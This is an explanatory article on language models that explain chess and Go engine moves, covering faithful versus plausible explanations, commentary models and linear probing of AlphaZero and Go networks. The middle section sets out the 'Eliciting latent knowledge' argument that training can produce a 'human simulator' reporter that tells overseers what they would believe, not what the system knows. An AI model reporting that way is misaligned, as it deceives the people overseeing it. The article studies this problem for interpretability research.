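# Large language models as explainers of game-playing systems and as interpretability tools

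## Game engines, human commentary and what an explanation has to do

A game engine is a program that plays a board game at high strength. Engines have beaten the best human players at chess since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov, and at Go since 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol. But they don't explain their moves. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write fluent reasons for almost anything but play chess far worse than an engine. For most of a decade, researchers have tried to combine the two so that a player can ask why an engine preferred a move and get an answer in words. Some now use language models more broadly to find out what happens inside neural networks of any kind. In both efforts, an explanation can read well but have nothing to do with how the system reached its decision.

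### How an engine chooses a move and what it reports

Chess engines combine a method of evaluating positions with a search through the positions that could arise. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source engine modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, evaluates positions with a neural network whose two main outputs are a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which is an estimate of the result. AlphaZero's network gave the value as one number between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). Lc0's network gives separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, which the engine reduces to a single number, in the simplest version by subtracting the loss probability from the win probability.

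The search then builds a tree of positions. As Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* sets out, each "visit" starts from the position on the board and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the engine passes the result back up, updating the average for every position on the path. At each branching the engine follows the move with the highest score on this formula:

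$$\text{PUCT} = Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N}$$

Q is the average value found so far beneath the move, P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the move's visit count, N_total is the visit count of the position above it, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 2 and the position has had 100 visits. A favourite move with P = 0.6, 80 visits and an average of 0.10 scores about 0.25. An unlikely-looking move with P = 0.05, 3 visits and an average of 0.20 scores 0.45, so the next visit goes there. If its average stays high, it will keep getting visits and may overtake the favourite. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

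Stockfish, another open engine that researchers often use, searches differently. It tries its own moves, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers, and assumes that each side will pick its best move. The number of possible sequences grows too fast to search them all, so the program drops most of them early and looks further along the important ones, such as checks. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, version 15.1 at a depth of 50 half-moves considers about 1.5 moves per turn on average, out of the 20 to 40 available. It therefore misses some short checkmates that an exhaustive search would find.

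A chess engine's output is brief. Lucidar's tutorial *How to use Stockfish in command line* shows the raw output for the opening position. At a depth of ten half-moves, it consists of a score of "cp 28" (28 centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn), the search time, the number of positions searched, and the principal variation. The principal variation is the sequence of best moves the engine predicts for both sides, here eleven half-moves that start with both king's pawns and two knights.

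The pawn unit no longer has its original meaning. Stockfish's developers have rescaled it so that an advantage of 1.00 means a 50% chance of winning a game between two equally strong copies of the program. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, use a formula from the chess site Lichess, 1/(1 + e^(−0.00368·cp)), which converts the same 100 centipawns into a win probability of 0.59. Anyone who wants to describe a score as "slightly better" or "winning" has to choose a conversion first.

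This output does not explain what is wrong with the second-best move in terms a player would recognise, or which feature of the position produced the 28 centipawns. Even the familiar labels "blunder" and "brilliant" come from websites that add them to Stockfish's numbers. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, call such engines "silent experts". Printing more of the search does not help much, because the full tree, though accurate, is cumbersome to interpret, as Cui and colleagues observe. They quote the former world champion Viswanathan Anand, who said in an interview that people can still disagree with engines but "have lost the ability to explain why".

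The gap in strength between engines and people is large, and players measure it in Elo ratings. A player rated 100 higher than an opponent should take about 64% of the points in a match, and one rated 400 higher about 91%. Ratings are comparable only within one pool of opponents. On Lichess, the median grandmaster has a blitz rating of about 2730. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that Lc0's network passes 2600 there when it plays its policy's first choice without search. Full Stockfish has exceeded 4000 on some engine lists, but its developers consider it almost impossible to rate on a human scale, because a person would first have to score at least a few draws and wins against it.

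### Language models and annotated games

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text. Further training on sample answers and human ratings turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. This training does not connect the model to a chess engine, so what it writes about a position draws on what people have written about positions and on whatever ability to calculate it has picked up. Some models now play as well as good club players. Bhaskar and colleagues had several models play 32 games each against engines of known strength and estimated ratings of 2201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Lichess scale. Both would still lose nearly every game to the engines whose moves they might have to explain.

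Chess and Go suit the study of explanation for several reasons. Both games have large archives of annotated play, in books and on internet forums, from which a model can learn how people explain moves. Much of what an annotator writes can also be checked. A short program can determine whether a bishop attacks a given square or a move is legal, and an engine can test whether a sacrifice works. Explanations of a loan decision or a film review are much harder to check. Strong engines are also open, so anyone can download Stockfish, Lc0 or the Go engine KataGo and inspect the numbers inside.

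Chess engines are stronger than every human commentator, so the archives of annotated games record the reasoning of weaker players. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a system that outperforms human-designed tools in some field probably represents something people do not yet know. If that holds for chess, an engine's network may have learned things that no annotator has named, and a language model that learned its vocabulary from annotators would have no words for them.

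### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard statement of the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations, on which everything else here depends. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process by which the system reached its output. The paper's example of a system that can give plausible explanations with no guarantee that they are faithful is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations. This also describes a commentary model, a language model trained to write what annotators write about a position or a move.

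An explanation that fits human play may not fit a game engine. In an endgame during its 2016 match, AlphaGo gave up some points for nothing, and many commentators called it a mistake. That would be a sensible reading of a game between people, because a human leader wants as many points as possible as a cushion against later errors, and one who throws some away has probably miscounted. Irpan (2016), a blogger, argued instead that AlphaGo was consolidating a won game and would not have given up the points if it had needed them. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo's networks on who won, with no credit for the margin, so a win by one point counted as much as a win by twenty. Irpan's explanation is the better hypothesis because it fits that training goal, but it is still unconfirmed because he did not look inside the network.

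An explanation can easily be faithful without being plausible. "Lc0 played this move because it had the most visits" correctly describes the last step of the search, but no player would learn anything from it. A true statement about the board, such as "the knight now attacks the queen", may still be unfaithful, because the attack may have played no part in the engine's choice.

Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the system well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human ratings, even from experts, therefore measure plausibility. Researchers use indirect tests instead, such as checking whether a method gives similar explanations for similar inputs on which the system made similar decisions. Each test rests on its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied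 Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with results that vary by task and model. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable, because compressing the system's behavior into an explanation loses information, so the explanation will deviate from what the system did on some inputs. They suggest asking how faithful a method is, and for which inputs. For a game engine, a method might be faithful for tactical positions but not for quiet ones.

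### What the explainer can see

How faithful an explanation can be depends partly on what information its writer had. If a language model receives only the position and the move, its input is the same whether the move came from Stockfish, Lc0 or a beginner who guessed well, so it must write the same kind of text in each case. That text can be true and instructive, but it will match the engine's reasons only by luck or because the engine and the language model happen to reason alike.

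An explainer with more access also receives the engine's outputs as text, such as the scores of several candidate moves, the principal variation or a small tree of variations. It can then report what goes wrong after the natural-looking alternative. If the engine searches, this explanation is arguably faithful in part, because the search did determine the choice. But at the end of each branch a network produced a number, and the text doesn't include the reasons for it. Leela Chess Zero also describes a setting that lets Lc0 play from its policy alone. In that case there was no search, and any variations in the explanation come from a separate analysis.

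"Faithful" has a different meaning at this level. Cui and colleagues call a description faithful when it preserves the engine's strategy, so that a player who reads it can find the intended moves. This aim is useful and testable, but it concerns what the engine would play, and a description could meet it fully while being wrong about why the engine chooses those moves.

The deepest access is to the activations, the numbers that a neural network computes in its inner layers while it processes an input. The recent Lc0 network that Bhaskar and colleagues use has 15 layers, and each layer produces 1,024 numbers for each of the 64 squares, close to a million for a single position. Everything that led the network to its policy and value passed through these numbers. Researchers can examine activations directly, for example with linear probes (simple classifiers that test for a given concept), or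 they can train a language model to take them as input. Access to the activations makes a faithful explanation possible but does not guarantee one, because a language model can make little use of them and instead repeat phrases that annotators usually write.

A language model that explains its own move is a separate case, because it is both the explainer and the player. There is reason to doubt that this gives it privileged knowledge of why it chose the move. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, a 2024 paper on how language models explain their own answers, conjectures that training on human ratings may reward convincing explanations at the expense of faithful ones. According to the paper, most evaluations also check only whether an explanation is convincing.

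QUEEN, a model built by Bhaskar and colleagues, illustrates the difficulty of explaining a game engine's moves. It takes in Lc0's activations, picks its own move and explains it, playing at an estimated rating of 2697. To check whether it was copying Lc0's policy and adding an explanation afterwards, the researchers tested it on 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves. It differed from Lc0's first choice in 53.8% of them, which is decent evidence against plain copying. The written reasons may still have had no influence on the move, since a model can make its own choice and then rationalise it. The disagreement also means that QUEEN's text explains QUEEN's moves, not Lc0's.

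### Two jobs for a language model

Researchers use language models for two purposes. One is to explain a particular decision to a person who wants to play better or to know whether to trust the engine. The other is to help study how a network works. Sharkey and colleagues make a related distinction in neural network research between asking why a model made a particular decision and asking how it solves a general class of problems. They define understanding a network's decision-making as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical end such as controlling it. The work has three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. A language model can help write the descriptions, but they still have to be tested.

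An explanation's usefulness to people is weak evidence that it describes how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights the words supposedly responsible for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system arrived at its answers. A chess explanation could likewise help students by teaching chess well, without describing any process inside the engine.

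There is also no reason to expect a network to work the way its explainers do. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, where a person would add and carry. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect, and an explanation based on carrying would have sounded convincing even though it was wrong.

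In one puzzle from Jenner and colleagues' study, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. An annotator would write just that, and it fully explains the move to a student, but it is only a hypothesis about why the network favours the move. The annotation would be just as true and convincing if the network had no representation of the mate and favoured the knight move because similar-looking moves tend to be good. To test this, the researchers ran the network, without search, on this position and on a slightly altered one, copied the activations for one square at a time from the altered run into the original, and measured the change in the probability of the right move. In the middle layers, the square that mattered was h4, where the rook would land two half-moves later. Over some 22,500 hard puzzles, the same intervention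 on the corresponding square lowered the odds of the correct move, on average, by an amount equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. That supports the annotator's account for positions of this kind, and Jenner and colleagues do not extend the claim to every position.

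## Language models trained on human commentary

The most direct way to get written explanations of a game program's moves is to train a language model on explanations that people have written. Researchers did this first for an arcade game and then for chess, in four projects between 2017 and 2023. The projects differ mainly in what a game-playing program contributed.

### How the training works

A commentary model learns from a large collection of examples, each consisting of a position, the move someone played there, and the comment a person wrote about it. The model goes through the comment one word at a time. At each step it receives the position, the move and the words so far, and gives a probability to every word it could write next. Training reduces a number called the loss, which for one comment is

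$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, \text{position}, \text{move})$$

where w_t is the t-th word that the person wrote. Suppose the comment is "attacks the queen" and the model gave its three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The product is 0.36, and the loss is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. Training changes the model's weights so that these probabilities rise, and repeats this over the whole archive.

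The formula does not refer to an engine. Suppose that of a hundred comments on positions the model cannot tell apart, sixty mention an attack on the queen and five mention a threat of checkmate. The model minimizes its average loss by giving the first remark a probability of 60% and the second 5%, even if the checkmate threat decides the game.

At test time, the model writes its own comment from the position and the move. Some systems always choose the most probable next word, which favours the most common remarks.

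An engine can contribute to this training by choosing the move to be commented on, supplying extra input, or helping determine which text gets a low loss. In the chess archives, people chose nearly all the commented moves.

### From Frogger to ChessGPT

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, used the game Frogger, in which a frog must get past cars and then cross on floating logs. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played and collected 225 actions, each paired with a spoken reason. From these they wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences, and used it to produce a reason for every possible step in the game. They then trained a network to translate each step into its sentence. The network received the action and the frog's position and map layout before and after it, but nothing from inside the program whose actions it was explaining.

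On three maps, the network's sentences matched the correct grammar rule 69% to 80% of the time, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common rule. This is good evidence that the network learned when a person would give each reason, but it isn't evidence about the program, because the correct answers came from the players.

The researchers also showed videos of three robots to 53 adults. The robots behaved identically, but one gave the generated reasons, one announced its actions ("I will move right"), and one displayed the numerical values it assigned to its options. Participants ranked the first robot highest and the third lowest, although the third robot's numbers were the closest of the three outputs to the robot's own calculation. One participant said that the first robot's remarks let them "get into" its mind. The network that wrote those remarks had no information about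 the robot's decisions, so accuracy about those decisions cannot explain the participants' trust. Ehsan and colleagues defined rationalization as explaining behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior", and acknowledged that the result need not reflect the true decision process.

A follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), kept the translation design and added the number of lives left to the input. It also varied how much of the game the network received to produce different styles of rationale.

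In *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games* (2018), Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues extracted about 298,000 pairs of moves and comments from 11,578 games on GameKnot, a forum whose members annotate their own games. Their model receives three groups of features. The first describes the move, such as which piece moved and what it captured. The second lists the pieces that attack the moved piece and the pieces it attacks. The third contains Stockfish's score before and after the move, sorted into ranges.

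Stockfish contributes only its scores, and these did not always help. They made the model's comments on the quality of a move more like the human ones, as expected, since a large drop in score usually means a blunder. But for comments that compare possible moves, adding the scores lowered the word overlap with the human text from 3.51 to 1.15 on one measure and from 29.5 to 25.4 on another. The fall may partly be noise, since this category had only about 5,400 sentences. It could also be because forum players compared moves by some standard other than Stockfish's.

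The model also did not learn to give reasons in the usual sense. Jhamtani and colleagues sorted the comments into six categories. They excluded planning and rationale, which made up 31% of the sentences, along with comments on the overall state of the game and general remarks, because these varied too much for a model to learn to reproduce them. The remaining comments described a move, judged its quality or compared it with others.

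Planning came back with Zang, Yu and Wan (2019), in *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine*, who built a neural engine into the commentary model. The engine turns the board into an internal encoding, from which it predicts a move and each side's chances of winning. The text-writing networks use the same encoding. For a comparison they also receive the engine's preferred move, and for a comment on plans they receive the moves that the engine expects to follow. The researchers trained the engine on 36 million moves from online games between players rated at least 2,000, and on games it played against itself. They then trained the engine and the writers together on the GameKnot comments, with a loss that adds three terms:

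$$L = -\log p(\text{move} \mid \text{board}) + (v - v')^2 - \log p(\text{comment} \mid \text{board}, \text{move})$$

Here v is the engine's estimate of the result and v′ is the actual result. The first two terms reward good play and the third rewards human-like text. Because all three terms depend on the same encoding, what the engine learns about chess can improve the comments. But no term compares the comment with the engine's reason for preferring a move. Joint training may even change the engine, since it adjusts the encoding to make human comments easier to predict.

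In *ChessGPT*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023) dropped the separate engine and treated everything as text. They continued the next-word training of a general language model with 2.8 billion parameters on 17.5 million online games, 3 million games between engines, 3.2 million puzzles, thousands of chess books, forum posts, and 245,000 annotated games with 1.3 million board-comment pairs. Engines supplied moves and, in some game records, numerical evaluations. The same model therefore learned to predict both eng
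moves and human writing, but the training data included no examples of engines' reasons to connect the two.

Such a model's answers can depend on the formatting of its training text. In the standard file format for chess games, a curly bracket opens a comment. When Feng and colleagues asked the base model which side was ahead, it chose correctly among three answers 43% of the time, and 54% of the time when the question ended with an opening bracket. The bracket contains no information about the position, but the text most likely to follow one is an annotator's verdict. The base model still could not write coherent commentary on request. A version trained further on questions and conversations did better.

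Later projects have replaced most of these designs. *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (2022) describes a model that learns to write comments that fit given tags, then takes its tags from Leela. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) uses only the test portion of the GameKnot data. It compares Jhamtani and colleagues' model, as a baseline, with OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o, which it tests both alone and with an engine's evaluations. Bhaskar and colleagues' QUEEN returns to linking a playing network with a writing network, but uses Lc0 instead of a home-made engine. Much of this work also replaces ChessGPT's approach, chess-specific training of a small model, with large general models connected to an engine.

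### What annotators omit, add and get wrong

People write comments for other people, so they leave out what the reader can already see. Jhamtani and colleagues give the example of a pawn move that blocks a check, where a commentator will mention the check rather than just say that the pawn moved. Zang and colleagues cite an observation from research on shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, that experts who criticise a bad move usually show the right one and ignore the other bad ones. An engine has to reject all the bad moves, but the comments used to train a language model rarely include those rejections.

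Annotators also write about things not on the board. About 30% of the GameKnot sentences were general remarks, a category that includes chess proverbs, gossip about the players and emotional outbursts. Examples include "Protect Calvin, Hobbs" and "Somehow, the game I should have lost turned around in my favor". Even among comments that were supposed to describe the move directly, raters who had passed a short chess test judged only 70% to be correct for the move. Many of the others contained information about the game beyond that move.

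An annotator's choice of topic is also hard to predict from the board. Jhamtani and colleagues trained a classifier on all their features to predict whether a comment would describe the move, judge it or compare it. It was right 33.4% of the time, no better than guessing among three options. Better features might improve the accuracy, but the result suggests that the choice of topic depends heavily on the annotator, and a commentary model imitates that choice too.

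ChessGPT's archive also mixes club players with professionals, and asking the model for an expert's answer may not produce one. Feng and colleagues told the base model that the players were rated anywhere from 700 to 3000, but the quality of its moves hardly changed, with scores between 58.9 and 59.8 on a scale where random play gets about 50. They suspect that the model learned one average policy and ignored the ratings. They did not run the same test on comments, but a model that averages over players when choosing moves may well average over annotators when explaining them.

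Some of these faults matter more than others. A joke about Calvin and Hobbes appears too rarely to affect what the model usually writes, and more data will dilute it further. More data does not correct omissions and shared blind spots, however. If nearly every annotator overlooks the same kind of threat, a larger archive only strengthens the model's tendency to leave it out.

### The human simulator and the direct translator

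The training objective rewards the model for writing what an annotator would write. This does no harm when the engine and the annotator have the same reason for a move, but when their reasons differ, a model that gave the engine's reason would have a higher loss, so training pushes the model towards the annotator's reason.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe this problem in general terms. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A second component, the reporter, has access to the system's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do well in training. A direct translator puts the information in the system's internal state into human terms, while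 a human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers agree as long as people can tell what happened. If someone replaces the diamond with a fake good enough to fool the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there.

In chess, the engine corresponds to the guarding system, the commentary model to the reporter, and the annotator to the person watching the video. In an invented position, White has a king on g1, a rook on d1, a bishop on f3 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a knight on c2 and pawns on f7, g7 and h6. The engine moves the bishop to e4, attacking the knight.

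A typical forum comment would be "attacks the knight", which is true but doesn't explain why the knight is lost, since an attacked knight can usually move away. The bishop on e4 also covers h7, the Black king's only escape if the rook checks on d8, so White now threatens checkmate with that check. If Black stops the mate by moving the king or a pawn, White takes the knight. If the knight blocks the rook's path on d4, the rook takes it. Suppose the engine's network represents all this, and that its preference for the move depends on it.

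The human simulator uses the position and the move to predict what annotators would say about a bishop that has just attacked a knight, and writes "attacks the knight". The direct translator finds from the engine's internal state that the evaluation depends on the squares d8 and h7, and writes that the bishop takes away the king's escape square, so Black has no time to save the knight. If the archive contains the forum comment for this position, the human simulator gets the lower loss. A strong annotator would see the mate, and the two explanations would then be much the same, but no annotator sees everything that the strongest engines detect.

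Removing false comments from the archive would not solve this, because "attacks the knight" is true. It would still be true if Black's g-pawn stood on g6, blocking the bishop's line to h7 and leaving the king a way out through g7, but Black could then move the knight. Because the comment is true whether or not the move wins a piece, checking it against the board does not show whether it gives the reason that mattered.

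The analogy is imperfect because a reporter has access to the system's internal state, while Jhamtani and colleagues' model receives only features of the board and a pair of scores. That is too little for it to be a direct translator of Stockfish, however it is trained. Zang and colleagues' model does receive an engine's internal encoding, so it could in principle learn either behaviour. The argument about training matters most for models of this kind.

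Christiano and colleagues argue that, for those models, if the human answers are perfect, both reporters have the same loss, and it is unclear which one training will produce. If the answers contain systematic errors, the human simulator can copy them and get a lower loss than the direct translator. They are fairly optimistic about dealing with the errors and suggest, for instance, penalising the reporter only when a person is confident that its answer is clearly worse than an alternative. In chess, this would stop training from penalising the direct translator for mentioning d8 and h7 when the annotator did not. But it would not reward the direct translator over a simulator that repeats "attacks the knight" unless the person judging saw the mate.

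Another idea is to discourage stock phrases by rewarding a model when its comments change with the engine's internal state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, considers a reward of this kind and gives a counterexample in which the rewarded model uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among answers a person might find credible. A commentary model could do the same, writing "attacks the knight" for one internal state and "improves the bishop" for another, without describing either state.

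*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) changes the training objective. It introduces a collection of 1,900 narrated games, about 500 hours, from the YouTube channel of the chess commentator Agadmator. The training reward for commentary on these games comes from an LLM judge, which scores the text for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. The judge has both the original narration and lines of play from Lc0, so a comment may earn credit for something the engine found and the narrator missed. The reward therefore depends less on matching the narrator's reason for a move. But the judge still has to guess why Lc0's network prefers the moves in those lines.

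### How often the annotator's reason is also the engine's

The best reply to this argument is that engines and people play the same game. Material, king safety and passed pawns matter to anyone who wants to win, and researchers probing chess and Go networks have found that they can read many such human concepts from the activations. If the engine usually favours a move for a reason that a good annotator would also give, a human simulator will usually be right about the engine without consulting it.

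Zang and colleagues' results give this reply some support. They trained one commentary model with a strong version of their engine and another with a weak version, which won 1 and lost 44 of 100 games against the strong one. The model with the stronger engine wrote comments closer to the human ones in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered five types of comment and three measures of word overlap. If human comments had little to do with what makes a move good, a better engine should not have made them easier to predict. However, the engine had learned partly from human games, and the researchers adjusted it further on human comments, so it may resemble people more than Stockfish or Lc0 does.

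A result from Feng and colleagues suggests the opposite. Alongside ChessGPT they trained ChessCLIP, which learns only to match positions and moves with the comments people wrote about them. Given a game and four comments, ChessCLIP picked the right comment 64% of the time, compared with 39% for the best ChessGPT model. But when it had to choose whether White was ahead, Black was ahead or the game was balanced, it agreed with the Stockfish engine only 38% of the time, where guessing would give about 33%. In this case, training on comments gave the model little of the engine's ability to judge who was winning.

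Shared concepts are also not enough to support the reply. An engine's network may represent king safety in a position and still choose a move for another reason. In the invented example, the attack on the knight and the mating threat are both ordinary human concepts, but that doesn't show which of them led the engine to choose the move.

To measure how often human explanations match an engine's reasons, researchers would have to establish those reasons independently. They could take a varied sample of positions, use causal interventions (changes to the network's activations) to find what the choice of move depends on, and count how often the usual human comment names it. Jenner and colleagues' experiment on Lc0 does part of this for tactical puzzles, and its result supports the human explanation. Puzzles are the easiest case, though, because a forced sequence leaves little room for rival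 explanations. When a quiet move slightly improves a position, an annotator may be choosing one of several plausible reasons.

A sharper test is possible for models that receive an engine's activations. It compares explanations of two networks that choose the same move in the same position, where interventions show that the choice depends on different things in each network. A human simulator would give the same explanation for both networks, apart from random variation, while a direct translator would give different explanations. None of the four projects ran either test. They evaluated the models' text by comparing it with human text or asking people what they thought of it, and a perfect human simulator would pass both kinds of evaluation.

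## Probing the network itself for human concepts

Human comments can also serve as labels for testing the playing network. Researchers check, usually with a linear probe, whether the network's activations differ between positions where annotators mention a wall and positions where they don't. Unlike training a model to write "White has a strong wall", this method examines the network that chose the move, but it doesn't produce an explanation that a player could read.

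### How a linear probe works

To build a probe, researchers pass many positions through a finished network and record the activations at one layer. They freeze the network, which means that they leave its weights unchanged. Then they fit a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, that estimates the probability that a concept is present:

$$p(\text{concept}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{z}_l + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

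Here z_l is the list of activations at layer l, w contains one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. Fitting changes only w and b. Suppose a layer has two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, and the fitted weights are 2 and −1, with b = −1. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probe gives the concept a probability of 0.82.

The researchers test the probe on positions they did not use to fit it, and repeat the procedure at every layer to find where the concept is easiest to read. The probe's weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations, called a concept vector. Some later projects use these vectors to tell a language model which concepts to write about.

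The classifier is deliberately simple. A large one could compute from the pieces' positions that a bishop attacks a queen, even if the network had never done so. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so if it detects the attack, the network must have done most of the computation.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a probe when the concept is rare. If 3% of comments contain a word, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 97% of the time. Researchers therefore often use the ROC AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

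A high AUC means little without controls. The network computes its activations from the board, so any information a probe finds in them was already in the position, but the network can put it into a form that a simple classifier can use. Fitting the same probe to the raw board shows how much a linear classifier can find without the network. Researchers also fit probes to a copy of the network with random weights, because a large layer of random combinations can make some concepts easier to read without any training. They also try to predict labels that should have nothing to do with the network's knowledge of the game, such as random numbers or everyday words. If probes for these labels do as well as the concept probes, the result isn't specific to the concept.

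### Go commentary as a set of labels

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) takes its labels from comments on the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed the games of lower-rated players. The 9,524 games on full-size boards contain 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words. The labels mark which of 30 common Go terms each comment contains. Another 60 words serve as controls. Half are the most frequent words in the comments, such as "the" and "white", and half are about as frequent as the Go terms, such as "hope" and "threat".

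They also wrote rules that detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls directly on the board. A wall, for instance, is an unbroken row or column of at least four stones of one colour. The rules produced labels that did not depend on what an annotator chose to mention.

The researchers probed two policy networks. One had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and played at about 1900 Elo on a Go server. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned by reinforcement learning, much as AlphaGo Zero did. For each word, they averaged the AUC over ten splits of the data and took the best layer.

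| Label | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Reinforcement network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four board patterns (mean) | found by rules | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 30 Go terms (mean) | found in comments | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| pincer | attack on a corner approach | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| fuseki | opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| ko | repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| eye | surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| sente | initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
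| force | requiring an immediate response | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the control words. They were also easier to predict in the imitation network than in a copy of it with random weights. The scores for the two networks correlated at 0.97, although the networks differed in design and training.

Much of the gap between 0.7 and 0.96 probably comes from the annotators. "Eye" scored 0.67 and 0.73 as a word, while the four board patterns, which include eyes, averaged far higher, and ladders had by far the lowest score of the four. The networks' activations therefore contain good information about where the eyes are. The probe is worse at predicting whether a reviewer will mention one. Like the chess annotators, Go reviewers often leave out what both players already know, as Tomlin and colleagues point out. Words such as "force" and "up" also have everyday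 meanings that add noise.

A high score also needs careful interpretation. "Pincer" and "fuseki" belong mainly to the opening, so a probe could do well partly by detecting that few stones are on the board. The control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than almost every Go term, presumably because it often appears with certain Go concepts. The raw board is a useful baseline because a linear probe can count stones there too. For most of the Go terms, the probes did best at middle to late layers, so the networks' computation made the words easier to predict.

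The board patterns were readable in the early layers. Tomlin and colleagues take the difference as a sign that written comments describe abstract features that simple rules do not capture. Reviewers may instead mention a feature when it bears on the next move, and the later layers may contain more information about that move. The data fit both explanations. The researchers do not claim that either network uses any of these concepts to choose its moves.

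### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

A network that learns from human games may contain human concepts simply because it imitates people. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned chess only by playing itself. For *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, probed its network at many points during training. They probed 20 layers, each with 16,384 activations.

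The team defined concepts with short programs instead of comments. Each program takes a position and returns a number or a yes or no. Some came from components of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as king safety, mobility and threats. The team wrote another 116, covering features such as pins, forks and contested files. They ran the programs on positions from 100,000 games in the ChessBase archive and fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions.

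For a concept with a numerical value, the probe is a linear regression, and the score is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

where c_m is the concept's value in position m, ĉ_m is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. A probe that always predicts the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The researchers added a penalty on the size of the weights, which forces the probe to rely on a small share of the activations.

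After 64,000 of the million training steps, the r² for Stockfish's total evaluation exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer on. A weighted sum of the network's activations could therefore recover most of Stockfish's evaluation, even though the network had never been given a human game or a Stockfish score. Many concepts could first be predicted from the activations at about the same time, around step 32,000, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing fast. A second training run gave similar results.

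Probe scores for threats and for material imbalance peaked at an early layer and then dropped sharply. The network may use this information and later discard it, or it may store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Checkmate threats by the opponent became steadily easier to detect through the layers, which suggests that the network works out at least some of the opponent's possible replies without any search.

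McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's prediction differed most from Stockfish's score. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore a capture in progress because its search will play the exchange out. AlphaZero limits the depth of its search differently, so its network has to account for the capture. The probe's errors in these positions therefore probably reflect a real difference between the engines.

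A low score is hard to interpret. Probes could barely predict the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop, but AlphaZero may still use this information. The penalty on weights makes it hard for a probe to use information spread over many squares, and pawns are usually the most numerous pieces. The score for a complex concept such as "threats" also depends on how Stockfish weights each threat, and AlphaZero's network may weight them differently.

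A more basic limitation is that a probe may score highly by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. Changing the position to separate the two is difficult because chess concepts depend on each other. If a queen is pinned against its king, moving it out of danger puts the king in check, so a test that changes whether the queen is threatened also changes whether the king is in check. McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation and not causation "in any forms".

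### Concepts that nobody has named

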